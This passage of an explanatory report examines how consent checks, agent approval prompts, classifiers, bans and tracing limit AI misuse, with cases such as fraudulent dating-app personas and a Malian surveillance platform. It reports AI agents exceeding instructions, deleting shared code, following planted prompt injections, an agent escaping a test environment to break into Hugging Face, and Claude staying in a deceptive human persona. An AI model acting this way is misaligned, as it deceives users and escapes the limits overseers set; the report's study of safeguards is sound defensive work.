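
Coercion is the hardest to detect because everything the company can measure looks correct. Cancelling the clone would help only if the speaker could do it without the other person's account. ElevenLabs' rule for professional clones makes this easier. Someone who wants to lend a friend their voice must create the clone on their own account and then share it, so the speaker controls it at first. This protection would fail if an abuser also controlled the speaker's account.

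A licence has a similar limit. Withdrawing permission can stop the next recording, but it can't recall an advert that has already gone out.

A consent check cannot prevent fraud when the fraudster clones their own voice or uses one of the ready-made voices that come with the product. Two of the scripts in the Speechify complaint show how common this might be. One caller claims to need a small fee for a parcel, and another claims to be from the tax authority. The victim doesn't know what either caller should sound like, so the fraudster doesn't need to imitate a particular person. A filter that checks the script might recognise the fraud, but the Consumer Federation of America's testers found no working filter in Speechify. The company's more recent API notes mention moderating requests but don't explain what that blocks.

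## What does asking users to approve an AI agent's actions prevent?

An approval prompt can stop an AI agent from doing something its user doesn't want, if the user reads it. It doesn't prevent harm that the user wants, because the user is the one who approves the action. A good consent check for a cloned voice, by contrast, requires approval from the person whose voice it is.

### How an approval prompt works

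An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by running commands, editing files, sending messages or making payments. When approval is required, the software around the model shows the user each proposed action and carries it out only if the user agrees.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally asked users for approval before running any command or changing any file, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Reading and searching files needs no approval because it changes nothing. Users can approve a whole type of command in advance.

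Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. It may be overeager and go further than the user meant. It may make an honest mistake, such as treating a shared database as a test copy. It may follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or file, known as prompt injection. A model could also pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic had not seen this in practice when it published the post. Anthropic's internal log records one agent that deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction and another that tried to alter a live database.

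A prompt gives the user a chance to catch any of these. Planted instructions should be the easiest to recognise, since users know they never asked the agent to send their passwords to a strange address. But users have to read the command and understand it.

### How often people say yes

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier figure was 93%. Anthropic thinks many people click without reading, but the approval rate alone isn't enough to establish that, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands if one in a thousand were dangerous.

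Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier, which reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

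Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, the tendency to respond less to a signal the more often it appears. But habituation can't be the whole explanation, because even early in a session testers failed to refuse about five in six. Some may not have understood the command. Others may not have cared much about a test system that held none of their own work, so people protecting their own files might do better.

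Adding the testers to the classifier would have achieved very little. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since an agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more work. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Anthropic didn't assign users to a method, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they were doing.

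Many users have also reduced how often they are asked for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to approve almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Users seem to pay more attention when they are asked to approve larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read them. This is a reason to ask for approval less often and about larger decisions. It doesn't prove that users would notice a dangerous plan, since they may reject plans for being dull or misguided.

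### What developers changed

Anthropic has moved most routine approvals from the user to the classifier. It introduced this "auto mode" in March 2026 and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August. In late October it began doing the same in most of its other Claude apps. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

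OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both modes with 720 prompt injection attempts. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks, so the approval system added very little to the models' own resistance.

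In an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, the classifier let 17% through. It had usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, asking Claude to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

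### When the user wants the harm

These figures don't cover malicious users. Anthropic's comparison of real sessions deliberately separated harm that users had asked for from harm that they hadn't, and the classifier generally treats an explicit request as authorisation. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address, but a determined user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

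In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) distinguish an "errant tool", which exceeds its user's wishes, from a "bad tool", which helps a bad person carry out their plans faster and on a larger scale. Approval prompts address errant tools. Riedl and Desai also point out that nobody can legally authorise an agent to break the law on their behalf. But a prompt only records the user's approval, without checking whether the user had the right to give it.

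Criminals already use agents in this way. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) describes a Cloud Security Alliance research note about a campaign in which three open-source agents allegedly worked together to break into at least 27 organisations. They took more than 600,000 credit card records from two of them. If the agents had asked for approval before each theft, the criminals running them would have given it.

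Having to approve every step would slow a criminal down if they couldn't turn the prompts off. A log of approvals might also help prove later that a person chose to do the harm. To stop the action itself, a developer has to rely on refusals, filters and monitoring, which don't depend on the user's agreement.

### When the user agrees and the shop doesn't

An honest user can also approve an action that affects another party who objects. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company, is about whether a shopper's permission is enough when Amazon objects.

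Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) told Perplexity to stop sending Comet's agents into the store. Amazon sued in November 2025, complaining that Perplexity didn't disclose when Comet was shopping for somebody. Amazon won a temporary order on 9 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

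The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out that order on 4 August. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American anti-hacking law. Comet runs on the shopper's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The judges concluded that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the shopper is the one accessing Amazon's computers.

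The ruling doesn't make the shopper's permission a substitute for Amazon's. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the ruling is narrow. The judges decided who was acting for the purposes of the hacking laws, but not whether Amazon has to allow the access. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

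On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court and relied more on contract law. By then the case was back in the district court, and no order barred Comet from Amazon's store.

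Amazon blocked Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September, without waiting for a court ruling. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the store from Muse. Muse's users saw a message saying that the agent's access broke terms "to which our customers have agreed". So the same shopper had authorised the agent and, by accepting Amazon's terms, promised not to use it.

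Amazon's reasons for blocking Muse mix its customers' interests with its own. It says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see their passwords. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A shopper might see that as an advantage. The Ninth Circuit was wary of giving Amazon too much control, and wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice".

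If the shopper is the one acting, they may also be to blame. An article from IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, argues that taking action against the users who deploy an agent may be more legally appropriate, since people are generally liable for what their agents do. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's post, worries that people could face serious legal trouble for failing to check whether each website they visit permits agents.

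### Banks and outside agents

On 13 October 2026, Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said that the bank wouldn't let "just any outside agent" into its systems because that was too risky for customers and the bank. JPMorgan blocks agents that log in with a customer's own details, even if the customer shared them willingly. The bank also has a stake in this because it is testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money (Brown, 2026, *The Insider Problem*).

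Other financial companies have set different limits. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 describes the positions of Schwab, Citi and Bank of America in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026).

| Company | What it allows | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Read-only data, such as balances, through a connector such as Plaid | Agents logging in as the customer, sending money or paying bills |
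| Charles Schwab | Planned: balances and investment research through a channel it controls | Unauthorised logins; transfers, even through the planned channel |
| Citi | Not stated | Outside agents logging in to accounts or transacting on its digital platform |
| Bank of America | Limited access; its chief executive wants a person to help authorise transfers | Not stated in detail |
| Scalable Capital (Germany) | Portfolio analysis, savings plans, and trades that the user approves | Payments and withdrawals |

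The bank Scalable Capital requires customers to approve each trade an AI assistant makes, and it doesn't let the assistant withdraw money even with their approval. An assistant that is confused or following planted instructions could therefore make a bad investment, but it couldn't send the customer's money to a stranger.

JPMorgan had given no timeline for letting agents do more, and its refusal still stood in late October. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* relayed an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report. If it's true, those customers had agreed to let the agent in but not to everything it did. Dimon has warned that customers who authorise an outside agent are responsible for that decision. No federal law fully settles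 how developers, deployers and users should share the losses.

### Whose approval would protect a third party?

An approval prompt can protect someone other than the user only if that person, or someone acting for them, can refuse, and the action can't go ahead without their approval. A bank can arrange this for its accounts because money can't leave them without passing through its systems. The bank also has staff, software and a reason to refuse.

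The bank or shop first has to know that it's dealing with an agent. Riedl and Desai point out that the law on human agents takes account of third parties, who need to know whom an agent represents before they can decide whether to do business. Computer scientists have mostly considered only the agent and its user. Meta and Sierra, a customer service company, are developing a protocol called Poppy, through which an agent would identify itself to a company and get the customer's permission. This would help companies deal with agents that use it, but an agent that logs in with a customer's password without identifying itself can still look like the customer.

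Inside an organisation, software can often identify the person whose approval is needed. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells Claude to "cancel my job", and Claude picks the job with the closest name, which might belong to a colleague. The system could send the approval prompt to the job's owner instead of the user. This would protect the colleague even if the user meant to sabotage their work, but everyone would wait longer for answers. Owners who received dozens of requests a day could also start to pay less attention to them.

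Limiting what an agent can access reduces the number of actions that need approval. Brown quotes Nadim Abdo of Microsoft, who argues that an agent should receive only the access its task requires, rather than automatically inheriting all of its user's access. But Brown points out that someone could still talk an expenses agent with exactly the right access into paying a false claim.

Security testing is a harder case, because the target's owner may have no relationship with the agent's developer. The developer could block the agent from the target until the owner publishes a one-time code there, instead of trusting a signed authorisation from the user. People prove that they control a website in much the same way. This check would be practical for a planned test of a company's own website. It would be slower for a large network with many owners, and an attacker who had already broken in might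 be able to publish the code too.

Asking the people affected by an agent's action for approval becomes impractical when there are many of them or when they have no link to the system. An agent about to email 10,000 strangers would have to contact all of them first to get their permission. Asking is even less workable for fraud and covert surveillance, because the request would reveal the plan to the victim, so the person responsible would choose an agent that doesn't ask.

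## What if the organisation deploying the system intends the harm?

An organisation that deploys an AI system to cause harm controls many of the safeguards that could prevent it. Bad-faith deployment means running an AI system with the intention of harming its users or others, whatever terms the deployer accepted. A fraudster who runs the chatbot writes its instructions and keeps its records, whereas one who uses an honest company's chatbot has to get past that company's instructions and may end up in its records.

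The instructions usually come in a system prompt, which the model receives before each conversation and users don't normally see. The deployer also decides what else the model is told about the business. In 2026, Anthropic found a platform that gave covert access to Claude to virologists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve. When Claude would refuse a biology question, the platform's developer wanted to send it to a more permissive model instead. The developer had described this as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code.

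The deployer often also collects the consent. A dishonest start-up that builds a voice-cloning app on another company's model, for example, can invent the speakers' permission and delete the evidence when a victim complains. The model's developer may have its own logs, but it has to know which customer to look at.

### Twenty dating apps

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a China-based studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them. The studio targeted users in the United States and advertised the apps as fully human. Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April.

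About three-quarters of the profiles users swiped through were AI personas. Messages and matches used up a quota, and users bought refills with in-app coins, so the studio had a reason to keep them talking. When no real person was available, the apps showed fake likes and visitors and played pre-recorded video. The software also tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

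The other profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did what Claude couldn't, such as appearing live on camera, which made the apps seem genuine. When they replied to messages, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

The personas sent roughly 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or about 500 each. That is 36 a day, which an active human dater could manage. The average user received at most 94, or about seven a day. Nobody would have found the number of messages in one conversation odd.

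The studio used the system prompt to instruct the personas never to reveal that they were automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. According to Anthropic, the prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion app, and neither the deception nor the way the studio made money was visible within any exchange. Many people knowingly chat with AI companions, and many would be annoyed if the companion kept breaking character. The studio committed the fraud outside the conversations, by telling users that the profiles were human.

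This explains most, but not all, of the failure. In a small number of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but still answered in character. Some of the users in these exchanges had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. The order never to admit being automated was also a visible warning sign. A model that always told the truth when someone sincerely asked whether it was human would have ended the deception for that person, even if it knew nothing about the advertising.

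### What could have caught the studio

Several safeguards had a chance to expose the network.

| Safeguard | What it could have noticed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Region block | A customer based in China | The studio got its access through resellers |
| Trained refusal | Users in distress, and an order never to admit being automated | Claude stayed in character in effectively all the sampled exchanges |
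| App store review | Apps that didn't match their description | The studio built the apps to behave differently during review |
| Users' own suspicion | Matches who avoided video calls | Paid workers made real video calls |
| Links between accounts | Many accounts from the same reseller networks | Anthropic banned the accounts it attributed to the studio |

A consent screen would have achieved little, since the studio would have written it and users had already agreed to use the apps on the basis of a lie.

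Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention to the network. The vast majority of the accounts, it reports, were affiliated with Chinese reseller networks, and its general measures against account abuse often disrupt such accounts. The studio therefore risked losing access because of how it obtained Claude as well as how it used it. A similar studio in a country that Anthropic serves, paying under its own name, would have avoided much of that risk.

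### A surveillance platform in Mali

The dating personas needed Claude for every message, but a deployer can also use a model to build something that works without the model once finished.

Anthropic banned a subscriber who had used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, ANSE. The subscriber was probably an independent consultant in Bamako. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry.

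Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records, and the consultant designed the platform to get around this. One component uses a language model to write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from this component, so ANSE's staff could request a dossier without showing any legal authorisation. The control was off by default, and the system kept the data indefinitely.

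A warrant works much like a consent check, except that a judge agrees on the public's behalf. It protects people because the judge doesn't work for the intelligence service. In Lakana 360, the service's own contractor decided whether the software would prompt for one. This matters because the US State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures, journalists and activists.

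The finished platform runs entirely on local computers with local models. Banning the consultant ended Claude's help with the design but did not affect the system ANSE already had.

The evidence for both cases comes from Anthropic, which hasn't published the conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) repeats the Mali findings but doesn't independently confirm them. Anthropic has an interest in showing that it catches misuse, although the Mali case isn't flattering because the ban came after the platform was in place.

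### What is left after a ban

Closing an account cuts off future help from the model but doesn't undo what someone has already built. How much harm a ban prevents therefore depends on whether the operation still needs the model. Banning the Malian consultant didn't stop what the consultant had already built, whereas banning the dating studio should have stopped its personas, at least until the studio found new accounts or another model.

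Other customers had also built usable tools before they lost access. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic reports that, by the time of the ban, the group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline. One of the Iranian units whose accounts Anthropic banned had already deployed its malicious browser extension.

If software will keep working after the customer's account is closed, the AI developer has to intervene while the customer is still building it. Much of the code for Lakana 360, like that for the Iranian tools, was probably too ordinary for a model to refuse. But the work also involved removing a warrant check from a system that covers a whole country's phones, which few honest projects need to do. Even so, if the consultant asked for that change in a separate conversation, it may have looked like a routine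 settings adjustment.

### How twenty safeguards fare against a dishonest deployer

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assesses twenty safeguards that act while a model is in use, including usage records, identity checks, output filters, rate limits and the power to cut a customer off. The adversary may be a developer, a deployer, a user or a fine-tuner (someone who retrains an existing model). Each role has three levels of capability, the highest being that of a state. Ansari rates each safeguard as adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable for every combination of role and capability.

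The table gives the number of safeguards, out of twenty, that are adequate against each adversary.

| Adversary | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuner | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Developer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The figures for developers and fine-tuners are low partly because these groups mostly act before anyone uses the model, so many of the safeguards don't apply to them.

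Ansari rates all seven of the measures that block or limit use, including filters and rate limits, as adequate against a deployer with few resources. A small company that rents a hosted model generally can't switch these measures off.

Only two safeguards are still adequate against a deployer of medium capability, and both rely on cryptography. One uses secure hardware to let an outsider confirm which model produced an answer, but the main AI companies don't yet offer it through their model services. The other digitally signs a model's tool calls so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. Neither would reveal that a dating profile is fake unless someone outside the company knew to check.

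None of the twenty measures is fully adequate against a highly capable deployer such as a state. The two cryptographic measures and rate limits are partly adequate, and the other seventeen are inadequate. The main reason is that a state can run models on its own infrastructure, where a supplier's filters, logs and identity checks don't apply.

Lakana 360 fits this explanation, but it also suggests that a deployer can escape a supplier's control with far fewer resources than a state has. One consultant with a Claude subscription did most of the engineering. The dating studio exposes a different weakness. It got past Anthropic's safeguards because its conversations looked ordinary, even though it didn't run Claude itself and couldn't disable the safeguards.

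The ratings are Ansari's own judgements, not test results. Ansari based them on documentation from four AI providers, which he searched by keyword instead of reading in full, and chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt. A second rater assessed how ready seven of the twenty safeguards were for use, and gave five of them the same rating as Ansari. Nobody independently checked the ratings for different adversaries.

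Another rater could easily give different numbers, especially in the middle column. Raters are less likely to disagree about the zero for state deployers than about the other figures, because it depends less on fine judgements. A deployer that runs its own model doesn't have to go through anyone else's controls.

### Vetting the deployer

Developers could investigate companies before letting them build on a model. This would screen out applicants with no real staff, address or product, give victims someone to sue, and make banned accounts harder to replace.

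But a determined deployer can come back under another name. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the virologists' platform in May 2026, but the operator regained access within days and was developing the platform within weeks, using consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The virologists also continued to reach Claude through partner companies with "zero data retention", an arrangement that leaves no record of the conversations.

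A dishonest company might also pass an inspection. The dating studio could have shown Anthropic a harmless role-play app and then marketed it as a dating service. Its apps already behaved differently when Apple and Google reviewed them, so another scheduled inspection might have found nothing.

Unannounced checks would be harder to prepare for. A tester could join an app as an ordinary customer, ask several matches whether they are human, and compare the answers with the advertising. Checking every small app this way would take too much work, but it might be reasonable for deployers with many users or complaints.

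Vetting is weakest when the customer is a government. The provider can confirm which agency is applying, but not whether the agency will respect the limits it accepts. Anthropic's policy already allows special terms for some governments.

### Looking across accounts and companies

Linking accounts helped Anthropic expose the distillation campaigns, and it can help expose dishonest deployers too. Shared proxies connected one reseller to a network of fake accounts that Anthropic had already banned. The reseller's customers included researchers studying relatives of smallpox. Shared infrastructure also linked two groups of accounts to one contractor that monitored dissidents for Chinese government clients.

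The content of the conversations can also form a pattern. For the dating apps, the pattern would have been thousands of different characters following the same stages and all avoiding video calls. An honest companion app might look similar, so the pattern would justify inspecting the app but not banning it automatically.

This method has little evidence to use when one person does everything through one account, as the Malian consultant did. Ordinary work can also hide the harmful part. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was developing attack drones, and eight of them had been used only for normal freelance work. Someone who checked a few of the accounts at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

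AI companies can also share what they find. The dating studio used Claude for the conversations and other companies' models for suggested replies and profile pictures, so no single AI company handled the whole operation. After banning the studio, Anthropic passed its findings to the other AI developers and gave Apple and Google details about the apps.

In another case, a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its platform led Anthropic to an account in Kenya. The account's owner was producing political tweets in batches of 50 and presenting them as spontaneous public opinion. Anthropic removed the account, though it judged that the campaign had not influenced any real people. The tip helped Anthropic find an operation that had moved between companies, but it probably prevented little immediate harm.

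The virologists' platform is a less encouraging example. Its operator returned within days, even though Anthropic had told the other affected AI developers and government authorities about it and worked with partners to take down its relay networks. Sharing could also harm honest businesses, because a mistaken report could cut a company off from several suppliers at once.

### Tracing an agent to its owner

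Suppose a user of a dating app suspects that a match is a bot. The user can read the messages but can't tell which company's model wrote them or who is paying for it. The model's developer has a record of the paying customer's account but doesn't know which of its many conversations to examine.

The same gap can exist when nobody is hiding. In 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack but couldn't identify the source from the traffic. The two companies linked the attack to the agent only when their separate investigations came together.

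Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect what the victim sees with what the developer has recorded:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts distinctive content where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent read the content.
3. It asks the developer to search the logs from that short period.
4. The developer finds the matching session and the account behind it.

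The simplest marker is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference code in a support message. A dishonest deployer could strip out such strings before they reach the model, so Chocron and colleagues also use markers that are part of the meaning. On a phone call, the marker might be a rare combination of topic and tone. The agent needs this information to respond sensibly, so removing it makes the agent worse at its job. In their experiments, the simple markers worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them, and the subtler ones remained effective against deliberate evasion.

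An investigator might have used this method on the dating apps by telling a match an unusual story and asking AI developers to search their logs for it. Finding the story in Anthropic's logs would have been strong evidence that Claude was writing messages for a supposedly human profile. The proof would have come from comparing the app with the logs, which no filter on a single conversation can do.

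The trace identifies an account, but not necessarily the person behind it. The dating studio used throwaway accounts and resellers, so an investigator might have learned only the reseller's name. Anthropic would still have known which accounts to close. The method also works only if the developer cooperates and has kept the conversations.

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose owners run the model themselves, which rules out Lakana 360. Tracing would have been difficult there anyway, because the people under surveillance never exchange messages with the system. They may not know it exists, and they have no obvious way to get a marker into its input.

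A government that means harm could also use tracing, for example by having its intelligence service find out who runs an agent for a dissident group. Chocron and colleagues want developers to accept only authorised requests with a legitimate basis and to keep records for audit. Developers would still have to decide which governments to trust with a customer's identity.

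## How much harm do restrictions prevent when other tools are available?

A restriction prevents less harm than the number of blocked attempts suggests, because some of the people it blocks get the same result with another tool. This is substitution. A fraudster who can't clone a voice on one website can try the next, and Mali's intelligence service already runs its surveillance platform on local models that no supplier can switch off. The harm that a restriction prevents is:

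prevented harm = attempts × share blocked × share of the blocked who find no substitute × harm per attempt

Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse a model and the company blocks 80% of them. If 70% of those 800 people find a substitute, 560 carry on and 240 stop. The company could truthfully report 800 blocked attempts, but it has prevented only 240. (These numbers are invented.)

When most blocked users find a substitute, a better filter prevents little additional misuse. Out of 1,000 attempts, raising the share blocked from 80% to 90% would prevent 30 more, while lowering the share of blocked users who find a substitute from 70% to 60% would prevent 80 more. A company can improve its own filter, but the supply of substitutes depends mostly on its competitors and on the developers of open-weight models.

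Restrictions also help by delaying people who switch to another tool. The 560 people who switch may need a few weeks to find and learn one. If they are hackers, and a quarter of their targets fix the relevant security hole in that time, the restriction prevents another 140 attacks. Delay helps less against a scam that will work just as well next month, although a fraudster who can't operate for three weeks still defrauds fewer people.

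The formula leaves out people who never try because they fear losing an account or going to prison. It can also give a badly wrong answer if the people who give up differ from those who carry on. The table divides the same 1,000 attempts between opportunists and determined users, where a determined user is assumed to do 100 times as much damage as an opportunist.

| | Opportunists | Determined users | All |
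|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 770 | 30 | 800 |
| Blocked, then find a substitute | 530 | 30 | 560 |
| Prevented | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Harm per attempt | $100 | $10,000 | $1,090 on average |
| Harm prevented | $24,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

Multiplying 240 by the average harm gives $261,600, almost eleven times the harm actually prevented. The restriction prevents 24% of the attempts but only about 2% of the harm. Anyone using the formula should therefore calculate each group separately.

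### What 832 banned accounts can't show

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed data on attempted misuse. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 actions.

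Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks, and 560 of them (67%) used it to develop malware. Only 54 used it to move between computers inside a network they had already entered, but those accounts had above-average risk scores. The share of accounts with a medium risk score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of that rise.

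These figures can't give a prevention rate, because nobody knows how many malicious accounts there were. Anthropic caught 83% of them if there were 1,000, but less than 1% if there were 100,000. The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned that year. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, so people who did little or hid their activity well are probably missing.

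A ban also does not mean that the misuse was blocked. The median account had used Claude for 16 techniques, so many of these people probably got a good deal of help before they lost access. The riskiest account belonged to a spying campaign that had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A banned person may return under a new account.

The risk scores don't measure harm per attempt either. They add up points for who the attacker is, how much Claude contributed and what the impact was or could have been. Someone who built working malware gets a score even without evidence that anyone used it. The scores help investigators decide which accounts need attention, but a rise in the average score doesn't mean that damage rose by the same proportion.

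### Six hours of expert work

Tests by outside experts give a better idea of how much a safeguard can withstand. At the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a team tries to get past the safeguards of leading models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) described two models, released six months apart, that differed 40-fold in the expert effort this took. The UK government said that the time had risen from minutes to several hours. In May 2026, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

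By the end of 2025, AISI had found weaknesses in every system it had tested. But few opportunists have the skill of AISI's specialists or would spend six hours trying, so a safeguard could block nearly all opportunists and hardly any well-funded attackers. To estimate the share of malicious users a safeguard blocks from the hours it takes to break, a company would need to know how much effort those users will make and how often one person's success helps others.

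Some models also have weaker safeguards than others, and an attacker can choose the least protected model. For example, Fable's filters worked against the Chinese developer Zhipu, but part of their effect was to shift Zhipu's misuse to other models.

### How far behind are the substitutes?

Other companies can do less about open-weight models than about any other substitute. The models' licences do little to restrain private use, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers can't withdraw a model once people have copies.

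Researchers measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones by counting the days since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the overall lag at 93 days on 3 December. The best open-weight model was then Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach its score. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Raschka counts only public models, so the leading companies may have had this level of ability for longer.

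The lag in cybersecurity is longer. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put it at six to seven months on 16 October 2026. The leading open-weight model on its measure was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). In July, AISI found a lag of four to seven months for two earlier models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so these figures don't show that the lag has grown again.

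The best open-weight model overall isn't necessarily the best at hacking. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights. Z.ai instead limited who could use GLM-5.3. In August it was giving the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but by October Epoch AI was listing it as an open-weight model.

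The size of the gap depends on the test too. GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark for finding known security holes, but trailed both on one for developing exploits. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to the capabilities an attacker would get.

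A lag matters only for harms that need a recent model. A fraudster can write a phishing email with an old model or with none, so a filter on the newest one does little to stop phishing. For a new capability, the length of the lag makes a large difference. Suppose that 100 people a month try to misuse it, that the company blocks 80%, and that 70% of those it blocks will switch as soon as an equivalent exists. Out of 1,200 attempts in a year, the restriction prevents:

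- 288 if an equivalent exists from the start
- 456 if it arrives after three months
- 624 if it arrives after six months

Six months is also a long time when the best models are improving quickly. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI considers it the hardest such network it has built. The testers had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result indicates what attackers might gain if those safeguards failed completely. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, people could be downloading a model with similar skills in the first half of 2027. That is uncertain, and AISI warned in July that its figures didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the big jumps that closed ones had made in the spring.

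Price is unlikely to discourage anyone from switching. One long run on an earlier simulated network cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. An equivalent run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

Attackers do use such tools. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) mentions models built for attacks, which appeared on darknet forums in early 2025 and run on private infrastructure. In August 2026, researchers found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported. But these attackers may never have tried a restricted model, so the cases don't show how often people switch tools after a refusal. The lag doesn't show this either, because it indicates when a substitute becomes available, while the formula requires the share of blocked people who then use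 one.

### What AI added for novices in a laboratory

Harm per attempt should include only the harm that the restricted tool adds. If someone would do just as much harm with a search engine, refusing to help them prevents no harm.

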